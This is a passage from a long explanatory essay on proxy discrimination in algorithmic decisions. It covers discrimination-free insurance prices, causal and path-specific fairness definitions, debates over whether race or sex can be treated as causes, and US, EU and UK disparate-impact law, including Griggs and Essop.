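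In these examples the insurer's total income equals its expected claims because the effects of sex and smoking add up. If the effects interact, the discrimination-free prices may bring in too much or too little. In an illustration by Lindholm and colleagues, they cover only 110.77 of 112 claims. The insurer can fix this by changing the shares used in the averaging, in this case by treating 48.3 per cent of customers as women instead of the true 44.8 per cent. The same shares still apply to every customer, so the price still doesn't depend on a guess about anyone's sex.

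### Experiments

Grabowicz and colleagues tested averaging on artificial data in which two features and the attribute all affected the outcome. As they increased the correlation between one feature and the attribute, a model trained without the attribute relied more on that feature. The averaged model kept the feature's influence close to its original level and had a smaller gap between groups. A method that requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups reduced the feature's influence below its original level and lost accuracy.

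Accuracy isn't a good measure in that experiment, because the test data contained the same direct effect of the attribute as the training data. In a second set of artificial data, only the second feature affected the outcome, and it had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute. Unlike the averaged model, methods that enforced group fairness began to use the first feature as its correlation with the attribute grew, because it helped to offset the gap between groups that the second feature created.

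They also used the COMPAS, Adult and German Credit datasets. They removed 500 African American defendants who had not reoffended from COMPAS to make its racial bias clearer. Most of the competing methods produced smaller group gaps than averaging did, so anyone mainly concerned with the group gap would prefer them. But these methods were less accurate, and they either used the attribute directly or changed the influence of the features most closely linked to it. All the models were simple logistic regressions, so the results may not carry over to more complex ones.

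### When the average is a causal effect

Suppose sex affects both smoking and claims, smoking affects claims, and nothing else affects both smoking and claims. Then the discrimination-free price is also E[T | do(X = x)], the average claims if everyone had smoking status x. If everyone were made to smoke, half the smokers would be women and average claims would be 250, which is the discrimination-free price for smokers. The unawareness price for smokers is 280, the average claims of the people who actually smoke, four-fifths of whom are women.

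This equality fails if smoking and claims have another common cause. If stress leads people to smoke and also makes them ill, part of the 100 is due to stress, and averaging over sex doesn't remove it. The average can also miss part of the feature's effect if the feature influences the protected attribute. For example, if the attribute is disability and smoking causes some disabilities that raise claims, averaging over disability leaves out the claims that smoking causes through disability.

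Lindholm and colleagues say their definition doesn't depend on causal assumptions. That is right if the goal is only to stop the insurer from inferring sex from smoking. But an insurer that wants to say it charges customers for smoking's effect on their health also needs causal assumptions.

The method also needs data on every combination of feature and attribute that it averages over. Lindholm and colleagues consider an insurer that records whether a customer has a degree from a girls' college. No men have one, so the insurer has no data on what men with such a degree would cost. The insurer could solve this by averaging as if everybody were a woman, but not if it also records degrees from boys' colleges. In that case it has to drop the type of college or assume, without evidence, that college type makes the same difference for both sexes. The method therefore does not work for features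 that reveal the attribute perfectly, which are the clearest proxies.

### The size of an allowed effect

Path-specific fairness puts no limit on the effect along allowed paths. Grabowicz and colleagues object that a lender could then use an allowed path for redlining. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a limit. If business necessity covers a path, they require that

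effect of A on Y along the path = effect of A on T along the path.

If it doesn't cover the path, the effect of A on Y must be zero. (Courts have their own tests for business necessity, and this condition is a proposal for making the idea precise.)

In the insurance example, suppose the path from sex through smoking is allowed and the direct path is forbidden. Sex changes the smoking rate by 0.6 and smoking adds 100 to claims, so the effect of sex on claims along the allowed path is 60. With a single feature and a linear model, the condition requires λ = b. The discrimination-free price passes because it transmits 60 along this path, while the unawareness price transmits 96 and fails. If an analyst groups several features into one path, the condition limits only their combined effect, so an insurer could give one feature too much weight and another too little and still pass.

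Plečko and Bareinboim use this condition to connect demographic parity with *predictive parity*, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the true outcome, whatever their group. A score can't satisfy both unless the true outcome is independent of the attribute. Their condition leads to demographic parity if no path is allowed, to predictive parity if every path is allowed, and to a compromise between the two if only some are.

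They applied the condition to COMPAS, using a graph in which race can affect the score directly and through criminal record, while age and sex are common causes. The table shows how much each part contributes to the gap between non-White and White defendants, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The signs are chosen so that the parts add up to the gap.

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
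|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal record | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows only the spurious part. COMPAS passes on that part, since 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2, but fails on the direct and indirect parts, which should be zero. If the court had also allowed criminal record, it would have compared the 7.7 with 5.1 instead of with zero. As before, the answer depends on the graph, and Rho and colleagues assumed one in which the direct and indirect parts were zero.

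### How thresholds amplify a gap

A score can meet this condition even when the decisions based on it do not. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that used to hire 49 per cent of female applicants and 51 per cent of male applicants. It trains a model on these decisions with sex as the only input, and the model correctly scores each woman 0.49 and each man 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5. This means it hires every man and no women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

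For each applicant, they define the *margin complement* as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The difference, 0.98, is the part of the gap that the threshold adds.

The same thing can happen along a path that everybody accepts. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have a PhD, and the company used to hire 60 per cent of applicants with a PhD and 10 per cent of those without, regardless of sex. It therefore hired 40 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. If it now applies a threshold of 0.5, it selects everyone with a PhD and nobody else, which means 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. The gap grows from 5 points to 10, although the scores are perfectly accurate.

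Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two forms of business necessity for such cases. Under both, the attribute's effect on the score along the allowed path must equal its effect on the true outcome. Under *weak business necessity*, the threshold also may not change that effect, so the gap through PhDs must stay at 5 points. Under *strong business necessity*, the threshold may add any amount to it, so the company may have a gap of 10 points.

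Weak business necessity can be hard to satisfy with a sensible rule. The company could hold a lottery that gives applicants with a PhD a 60 per cent chance of being hired and those without one a 10 per cent chance, but it would reject many applicants it rated highly and hire some it rated poorly. A threshold can also shrink a gap. If one group's scores are all 0.6 and another's are all 0.9, everybody passes a threshold of 0.5. Weak business necessity would rule out that result too.

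In data from a Boston hospital, Plečko and Bareinboim modelled a rule that would keep half of the intensive-care patients under close monitoring, choosing those most likely to die or to stay longer than ten days. They estimated that the direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than White patients to be in the monitored half, and that the threshold added to this effect. Differences in age, sex and medical condition made Black patients more likely to be in that half. The threshold's contribution to the direct effect was large for only a small number of patients.

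### Tainted outcomes and inherited disadvantage

All these methods use the true outcome as the standard for how much weight a feature deserves, so they depend on an accurate record of that outcome. Averaging can remove a bias that depends on the attribute itself, as when the loan officers charged by race. But suppose the officers had redlined instead and charged β₀ − x₁ − x₂. A full model trained on their decisions would give zip code a weight of 1 and race a weight of 0, so averaging over race would change nothing. Similarly, if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model that predicts arrests will give neighbourhood too much weight even if race is one of its inputs.

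Grabowicz and colleagues reply that an analyst should treat a feature separately if it has an unfair relationship to the attribute, either by leaving it out or by correcting it before use. This is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which relationships are unfair, just as somebody has to label the causal paths. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could skip this step, deliberately or not, and still present its model as fair.

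Their example of a correction uses a salary that depends on job skills, s, and on racial discrimination by employers, so that x₁ = s + A. If the bank averages over race only in its own model, it charges β₀ − x₁ = β₀ − s − A, and the employers' discrimination affects the interest rate. If it first applies the same averaging to salary, the interest rate depends only on skills. But an underpaid borrower has less money for repayments, so the corrected salary may predict repayment less well than the actual one. The lender would have to bear any resulting losses or pass them on to other borrowers.

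When the analyst knows a feature's value, Grabowicz and colleagues remove only the attribute's influence and keep the person's own deviation. In the earlier example, Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific correction added 10 points to each Black applicant's neighbourhood rating. With groups of equal size, Grabowicz and colleagues would add 5 points for each Black applicant and subtract 5 for each White applicant. Both corrections leave the same differences between applicants. But shifting ratings towards one group's level can make predictions too high or too low overall, and moving both groups to their average avoids this. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that, in linear models, their correction is always at least as accurate as the path-specific one.

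Even if the outcome is recorded perfectly, an accurate weight preserves inherited disadvantage. Suppose homes in formerly redlined areas still lose value more often, and this causes defaults among owners of any race. Neighbourhood then warrants a positive weight by every standard in this section, and Black applicants will have lower scores on average because they are more likely to live there. Lindholm and colleagues accept that their method can't correct for historical or current injustice, since swapping the labels "woman" and "man" in their example would leave the method unchanged.

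### The gap that remains

The discrimination-free price generally violates demographic parity because it can leave a gap between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) argues that this isn't a fault of the price. Its example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute correlated with both. Expected claims equal X₁, while X₂ affects only how much claims vary around that average. The attribute provides no information about claims beyond the two features, so the obvious price is X₁, whether or not the model includes the attribute. Yet this price violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

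The violation of predictive parity is less serious than it sounds, because among customers who pay the same price, the variability of claims depends on the attribute but the average doesn't. The violation matters more in the smoking example. Women and men who smoke both pay 250, but the women cost 300 on average and the men 200, and no price that ignores sex can avoid this mismatch.

Their stronger argument is that demographic parity would distort competition in the market. It would forbid an insurer to use X₁ if X₁ is correlated with the attribute among its customers, but allow a competitor to use it if there is no such correlation among its own. However, discrimination-free prices may also depend on an insurer's mix of customers. If smoking raises women's claims by more than men's, an insurer with a higher share of women will give smoking more weight, unless all insurers have to use the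 same shares of men and women when averaging.

People who care about the size of the gap may want to limit even accurate weights. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on a variable's "permissible proxy power" as courts and developers learn more about what variables reveal. Setting a cap would mean choosing how much disadvantage to tolerate, which regression cannot determine.

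### Getting data on the attribute

To calculate m(x, a), a firm needs to know the protected attribute of at least some of the people in its data. Many firms don't collect it, and some customers would not want them to. An unaware model doesn't need this data, which is a large part of its appeal. Prince and Schwarcz list two duties among their possible remedies: to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, and to collect and disclose data on protected groups. Firms would find it hard to fulfil the first duty without collecting the data that the second requires.

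Insurers may be able to calculate discrimination-free prices even if they know the protected attribute for only some customers. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to predict a customer's claims for every value of the attribute at once, and to predict the attribute where it is missing. On artificial data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many records lacked the attribute, it did much better than a network trained only on the complete ones. The network has to learn to infer the attribute to keep that inference out of the prices, which some customers may find hard to accept.

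Another solution is to add noise to the attribute. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) consider a trusted third party that holds a randomised record of each customer's attribute. Each record is correct with a known probability π, so nobody can be sure of any customer's true attribute. The insurer sends the third party the other features and the claims, and the third party fits a model for each group and returns the discrimination-free prices.

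Suppose π = 0.8 in the smoking example. An insurer that treated the noisy records as correct would charge smokers 272 and non-smokers 128, which is closer to the unawareness prices than to the discrimination-free ones. But because π is known, the insurer can recover the true figures. In the records, 68 per cent of smokers are women, so the true share must be 80 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A similar calculation recovers the average claims of 300 and 200. Zhang and colleagues extend this to other models by reweighting the errors during training.

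Privacy makes the estimates less precise. With two groups, the sampling error in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee grows by a factor of 1/(2π − 1), which is 1.25 if π = 0.9 and 2.5 if π = 0.7. At π = 0.7, an insurer would need about six times as many customers to get the same precision. If π is unknown, they estimate it from customers whose other features reveal their attribute with certainty, so the correction then requires a perfect proxy. Among graduates of a girls' college, for example, π would be the share of records that show a woman.

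Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their method could handle errors in attributes that a firm has estimated from outside data. This seems doubtful, because their proofs require the errors to be independent of the customer's other features and claims. For instance, estimates of race from surnames and addresses are more likely to be wrong for a Black applicant in a mostly White area than for one in a mostly Black area. The errors then depend on neighbourhood, the feature whose weight the lender is trying to correct.

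## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

The arrow from A to X in the redlining chain represents the claim that race affects where people live. Natural effects and counterfactual fairness also depend on what would have happened to a person had their race been different. Some statisticians object that nobody can change a person's race, so this counterfactual has no clear meaning. Other critics argue that where people live is part of what race is, so race is not a separate attribute whose effect could pass through the neighbourhood.

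### Changing a person's race

Statisticians usually define the effect of a treatment on a person as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. This requires that each person could have been treated or untreated. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who helped develop this approach, coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes Holland's 1986 argument that a person whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit".

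Being unable to run an experiment in practice isn't a serious problem by itself. Researchers can't ethically force people to smoke, but we know what that experiment would look like and can estimate its result from other data. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that personal identity matters less than whether we can vary race independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, we couldn't distinguish an effect of race from a difference between two kinds of people.

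It is also unclear when the imagined change of race should take place. The lender described earlier ignores race, but its approval rate is 15 points lower for Black applicants because they live in different areas. Changing a Black applicant's race on the day of the application would make no difference. Changing it before birth would, on average, raise the chance of approval by 15 points, because the applicant might have grown up and settled somewhere else. But as Weinberger says of a similar thought experiment about hiring, someone who complains about last week's decision is presumably not asking about a whole different life in which they might never have applied.

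Kohler-Hausmann explains that the standard definition excludes treatments that require a different past. We can't isolate how inaugurating Hillary Clinton instead of Donald Trump in 2017 would have affected Washington's metro ridership, because many earlier events would also have had to be different. An applicant's neighbourhood also depends on years of earlier events, so an analyst has to either change the applicant's race in the hypothetical long before the application or leave the neighbourhood as it is.

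### A more modest reading of race coefficients

A race coefficient in a regression is the difference in outcome between racial groups that remains after adjusting for other variables. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) defend a causal reading of such coefficients that doesn't involve changing anyone's race. They ask how large a gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other variable, such as income or neighbourhood.

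In the earlier example with a total gap of 23 points, the lender also penalised Black applicants from highly rated areas. Raising the share of Black applicants in those areas from 40 to 70 per cent, to match White applicants, would remove 9 points of the gap and leave 14. These figures match the natural effects calculated from the lender's approval rates for Black applicants, but here we imagine changing only where people live, not their race.

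This reading still assumes that neighbourhood and approval have no hidden common cause. The answer also depends on the stage of life at which the analyst equalises people's circumstances. VanderWeele and Robinson point out that a race coefficient has a different meaning if the regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life rather than later. Equalising childhood incomes may also change adult incomes, but not the reverse.

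This reading suits a government that wants to narrow a gap. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the lender refused them because of their race, since it doesn't explain the remaining 14 points.

### Race and sex as made up of their supposed effects

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about whether race can be manipulated misses the main problem, which is the assumption that race consists of signs such as skin colour. Those signs can be changed, as when the comedian Eddie Murphy wore make-up in a 1984 television sketch to find out how New Yorkers treat a White man. On the constructivist view that Kohler-Hausmann defends, racial categories arose from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law. These social relations make the category, and skin colour marks a person's position in them.

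In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use this point to object to causal graphs. Causal graphs rely on *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. For example, when we cut the arrow from race to neighbourhood, we assume that the arrow from race to the decision keeps its meaning.

Modularity fails if one variable partly constitutes another instead of causing it. A cause is separate from its effect and comes first, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Constituents make a thing what it is at a given moment, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. We can't find out how water behaves with one hydrogen atom missing, because it would then be a hydroxide ion.

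Their main analogy is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that we could send all Catholics to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. But Catholicism without Mass would be a different religion, even though an individual Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic.

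To argue that sex is similar, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns us, because attached earlobes have no social significance. They would have some if people with attached earlobes were steered towards certain subjects and careers. But a causal graph of sex treats such patterns as effects of sex. If these patterns are what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, a graph that separates sex from them leaves out what concerns us.

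How far this objection applies depends on what race includes. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "thin" view, on which race consists only of appearance and ancestry, from a "thick" view that adds social circumstances. On the thin view, neighbourhood is separate from race, so the causal chain A → X → Y is possible. But if race includes housing conditions, as it does in one thick account they cite, the chain runs from race to neighbourhood, which is already part of race.

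The thick view seems to imply that a Black person could become White by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that a circumstance can be part of what makes up race without being enough to change it. This is reasonable, but it means that an individual's race and neighbourhood can vary separately to some extent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this about individuals but think we can't separate the categories.

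### What it means to hold department choice fixed

The usual causal analysis of Berkeley admissions compares how a department would treat a man and a woman who both applied to it. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example, we find the direct effect of sex by imagining that we make everyone apply to mathematics and then change the sex on their forms.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that "math is a male-y thing". More men apply, and people associate the subject with men, which is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society. A man who applies to mathematics does what people expect and a woman does not, so an admissions committee might take her choice as a sign of unusual commitment or as a mistake. Even with the department held fixed, the choice therefore has a different significance for a woman than for a man. If women and men applied in equal numbers, mathematics would no longer be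 a male subject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that we can use admissions in that imagined world to judge whether admissions in ours are discriminatory.

Department A's admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men, which is evidence against a claim that it favoured men. But only 6 per cent of the women who applied to the six largest departments chose Department A, compared with 31 per cent of the men, so those women may not have been typical of female applicants. Mossé and colleagues argue that a comparison involving unusual people can still be relevant if we think the people being compared deserve similar treatment. On the constitutive view, we can compare the admission rates but can't call the 20-point difference the effect of sex alone.

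The objection is also stronger for large changes than for small ones. One more woman applying to mathematics wouldn't change what the subject means. VanderWeele and Robinson's reading is more open to this objection because, in the lending example, it involves moving three in ten Black applicants to highly rated areas. That might change the ratings themselves, or what lenders infer from them.

The verdict can also depend on what we hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (US Supreme Court, 2020), an employer had fired a gay man. If we change his sex but not the sex of his partners, we compare him with a woman attracted to men. She would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. If we instead hold his homosexuality fixed, we compare him with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. Weinberger, who defends causal tests in other cases, agrees that facts about the individual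 can't settle which comparison is right.

Kohler-Hausmann describes a similar problem in 18 robbery-sting cases in New York, in which none of the 95 defendants was White. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose evidence, partly because the defendants couldn't identify a comparable White person whom the agents had passed over. The more differences between groups a court holds fixed, the harder it is to find such a person. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a court can decide where to stop only by relying on a moral account of which differences should count.

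### Perceived race and signals

Weinberger discusses a proposal by Greiner and Rubin to study the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race instead of the effect of race itself. This solves the problem of timing, because an experimenter can change what an employer believes without changing the applicant's past. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this approach the predominant view in the causal inference literature and say people commonly equate the resulting effect with disparate treatment.

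However, treating perceived race as the cause gives up the arrow from A to X. Weinberger points out that an employer's perception of a candidate's race can't explain the qualifications the candidate already has. A lender's perception likewise can't explain where an applicant lives. A race-blind lender never perceives race, so the effect of perceived race is zero and the 15-point gap disappears from the analysis. Mossé and colleagues add that a form of the constitutive objection also applies to perceived race, since perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving their name and education.

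Weinberger proposes manipulating a *signal* of race, such as the name on a job application. The experimenter changes the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant's race had been different, without changing the applicant's race. Weinberger compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters only because of how society values art, but whether a painting is authentic is still different from how it is described.

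Experiments with names can reveal racial discrimination when the name is the only clue to a person's race. Such experiments work less well when people interpret everything about a person in light of race or sex. After the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, some academics staged a version with a male Clinton and a female Trump who copied the originals' words and gestures. Many of the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex did her no harm, because people may react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A better test might change the gestures too, but it is hard to decide how much else to change. Weinberger accepts that a causal test may have no clear meaning in such cases.

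Weinberger also sets aside redlining through proxies as a more complicated problem. Changing an applicant's neighbourhood would show how much weight a race-blind lender gives it, but not whether neighbourhood serves as a signal of race.

### Splitting race into components

Sen and Wasow, as Weinberger describes their view, treat race as a "bundle of sticks", or elements, and researchers can study the effects of the elements they can change. If neighbourhood is one of these elements, its effect on the race-blind lender's decisions is an effect of part of race, not of a separate attribute that causes neighbourhood. Researchers can therefore accept much of the constructivist view and still run experiments. But Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow don't explain which elements belong in the bundle or how they relate to the whole.

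Mossé and colleagues try to supply this relationship with *causal abstraction*, which uses two causal models at different levels of detail. Their example is a bird that pecks at anything red. In a detailed model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson or scarlet, while in a simpler one it pecks because the object is red. Red doesn't cause crimson, so the two belong in separate models, linked by a rule that translates shades into colours. Similarly, a detailed model can contain a person's name, ancestry and neighbourhood, while a simpler one contains race. Changing race then means changing some of these details, and each model can be modular.

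The translation is exact only if every detailed change that counts as the same change of race has the same effect. The race-blind lender fails this test, because changing an applicant's neighbourhood can alter the chance of approval by 50 percentage points, while changing the applicant's name has no effect. An analyst could combine these into one "effect of race", but would have to decide how much weight to give each. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral, and that whether race works as a cause at all is largely an empirical question. Their reply shows that causal models can represent a constructed category, but race may still have no single effect on a particular decision.

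They also separate the question of whether a person treated badly because of race would have been treated better as a member of another race from the question of whether that person would have been treated better if race itself had been constituted differently. They apply both questions to direct discrimination, but the second seems to suit redlining well. If being Black had nothing to do with where people live, α would be zero and the race-blind lender's gap would close.

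### Letting the features change

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, reply that critics overlook a strength of structural counterfactuals, the kind that counterfactual fairness uses. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. A traditional test compares her with men who have similar finances. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and compare her with men whose finances are close to those estimates.

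This answers the complaint that tests of discrimination change sex and unrealistically keep everything else the same, but not the constitutive objection, because the model still treats sex as a separate variable that produces salaries through an equation. Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no ground truth about which model is right, and the model is based on a view that the people involved have agreed on.

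Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy rather than on A, partly because interventions on race or sex are so hard to conceive, especially for an individual. An auditor can enter a different neighbourhood on an application and measure the change in the decision without a theory of what race is. But the result shows only how the lender uses neighbourhood, and someone still has to justify treating neighbourhood as a proxy.

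### Which definitions survive

If the constitutive objection succeeds, any definition that requires a separate change to A, or an arrow from A to X, loses its meaning.

| Definition | What we have to imagine changing | If A is not separate from X |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Nothing | Survive |
| Proxy use, based on association and influence | An intermediate result in the rule | Survives |
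| Discrimination-free price | Nothing | Survives |
| No proxy discrimination, do(P = p) | The proxy | Survives in part |
| Gap remaining after equalising a feature | The feature, for a whole group | Doubtful |
| Unresolved discrimination | Nothing, but it needs arrows from A | Fails |
| Natural and path-specific effects | The attribute | Fail |
| Counterfactual fairness | The attribute | Fails |

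The group gap λα doesn't require treating race or sex as a cause if α is only the difference between the groups' average ratings, since λ doesn't involve A at all. The test based on do(P = p) also avoids this assumption when an auditor changes only an entry on a form. If the proxy also affects other features, such as credit history, estimating its influence may require adjusting for race as a common cause, which again treats race as a separate cause. Prince and Schwarcz's definition partly depends on the same assumption. We can check whether a feature stops predicting claims once the data include sex without treating sex as a cause, but we do treat it as one if we explain that women make fewer claims because sex affects how they drive.

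Even the surviving definitions may need a new interpretation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the idea of a proxy involves the same mistake as causal graphs. If neighbourhood is part of what race is, a lender that penalises people for their neighbourhood is acting on race itself, not on a stand-in. They therefore doubt the usual grounds for distinguishing disparate treatment from disparate impact. They don't conclude that every such decision is wrongful, because that also depends on a moral theory of how people in each group ought to be treated.

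## What courts and regulators ask

Courts distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, which defendants can justify much more easily. In a disparate impact case, a court asks whether a rule put a group at a disadvantage and whether the decision-maker had a good enough reason for it. Judges rarely draw causal graphs, but their tests require claimants to prove something about the links in A → X → Y.

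### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina restricted its Black employees to the labour department. The highest-paid worker there earned less than the lowest-paid worker in any other department, according to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for work outside the labour department. It added a written test on the day Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment, took effect.

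These requirements made no mention of race, but they excluded far more Black people than White people. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company had not studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted job performance, and employees who had joined the better departments without meeting either requirement continued to perform well. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company did not intend the requirements to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The diploma (X) depended strongly on race and weighed heavily in access to the better jobs (Y), but nobody had shown that it predicted job performance (T).

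The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees anyway, because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could still use diploma requirements or tests if it showed that they were related to job performance.

The Court also recognized that diplomas and test scores depended on race because segregated schools had given Black pupils an inferior education. Duke Power did not run those schools, but it was liable for relying on the diplomas and scores.

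### The US test

The Supreme Court made the test harder for claimants to meet in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). An Alaskan salmon company had mostly non-White workers in its canneries and mostly White workers in its other jobs. The Court held that this difference was not enough to establish a case, and that claimants had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also left claimants with the burden of persuading a court that the practice was unjustified. In 1991 Congress moved that burden to employers but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

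The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion that attacks the way regulators have applied this law, sets out the three steps that resulted:

1. The claimant shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
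3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

Picking out one practice is hard in a model that combines hundreds of features. The statute partly addresses this by letting claimants treat a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

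Title VII does not specify how large a difference in selection rates must be to show adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths guideline, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of that of the group with the highest rate. The race-blind lender described earlier approved 50 per cent of Black applicants and 65 per cent of White ones. An employer with those selection rates would have a ratio of 0.77, just below the 0.8 threshold.

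The guideline is based only on selection rates, so two rules can get different results under it even if they give a feature the same weight. In the first example of a 20-point gap in average scores, Black applicants' approval rate was 32 or 92 per cent of the White rate, depending on how widely neighbourhood ratings varied within each group. Only the 32 per cent figure would count as evidence of adverse impact.

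The Uniform Guidelines require an employer to validate any procedure that has an adverse impact. One accepted method is to show that the procedure predicts, or is significantly correlated with, important elements of work behaviour. This shows that X predicts T, but not why. Suppose postcode predicts which workers leave within a year, but only because it identifies workers of one race, whom supervisors treat badly. Prince and Schwarcz would call postcode a proxy here, but the correlation is real, so a validation study could find it. An analyst would have to add race to the regression to see the problem.

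The third step depends heavily on whether an alternative must work as well as the original. In the smoking example, the discrimination-free price cut the gap between women and men from 96 to 60 but raised the typical error from 40 to 50, so it would fail a strict test that required equal performance. A strict test also favours employers who use models optimised for accuracy, because claimants will struggle to find a more accurate rule.

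### The EU and UK test

The EU's Race Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The decision-maker has a defence if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". Under a 1997 directive on sex discrimination, a rule was indirectly discriminatory only if it disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The newer definition has no numerical element, and a likely disadvantage is enough.

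The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination in nearly the same way, but also requires that the rule put the individual claimant at the disadvantage. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court applied this definition in 2017 to disputes over a promotion test and the pay of prison chaplains, in a judgment reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*.

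Prison chaplains' pay rose with length of service. Before 2002, the Prison Service did not give Muslim chaplains salaried jobs, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify them. In April 2011, Christian chaplains earned £33,811 on average and Muslim chaplains £31,847. An imam, Mr Naeem, argued that the pay system was indirectly discriminatory. Religion affected length of service, which affected pay, so the case had the form A → X → Y.

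By the end, everyone accepted that the Prison Service had a legitimate aim of rewarding service and experience during an orderly move to a shorter pay scale, but they disputed the means. When Mr Naeem became an employee, chaplains took 17 years to climb the scale, but an employment tribunal found that they needed at most six to reach the professional standard. The scale therefore rewarded years of service that made little difference to the work. An appeal tribunal suggested remedies, such as backdating his service or freezing the pay of people higher up the scale.

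Lady Hale, giving the Supreme Court's judgment, agreed that a tribunal should consider whether an employer could remove the disadvantage faster. But this was a question of fact, and the first tribunal had found the disadvantage to be no more than necessary, so Mr Naeem lost. The proportionality test can therefore limit a feature's weight, though in practice the result depends on what alternatives the parties put before the tribunal.

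### Which link the claimant has to prove

In the other dispute, 49 Home Office employees challenged the Core Skills Assessment, a test that staff had to pass for promotion to certain grades. Occupational psychologists had found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 per cent of the White rate, and that the rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4 per cent of the rate for younger candidates. Each difference had a one in 1,000 likelihood of arising by chance, and nobody knew the reason for either.

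The Supreme Court held that claimants have to prove that a rule put both their group and themselves at a disadvantage, but not why it did so. It rejected the Home Office's argument that the claimants had to explain why their group did worse and show that each of them had failed for that reason. Lady Hale gave the example of a job that requires a high chess grade. The requirement would put women at a disadvantage because their chess grades are lower than men's on average, even though experts have not agreed on why.

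Lady Hale added that the reason for a group's disadvantage could be genetic, social or another rule, and that the employer need not control it. The rule and the reason behind the disadvantage are both causes, and "removing one or the other would solve the problem". The same is true of λ and α in the simple model. A claimant under *Essop* has to show that the groups fare differently and that the rule's use of X produces the difference, but not that A causes X.

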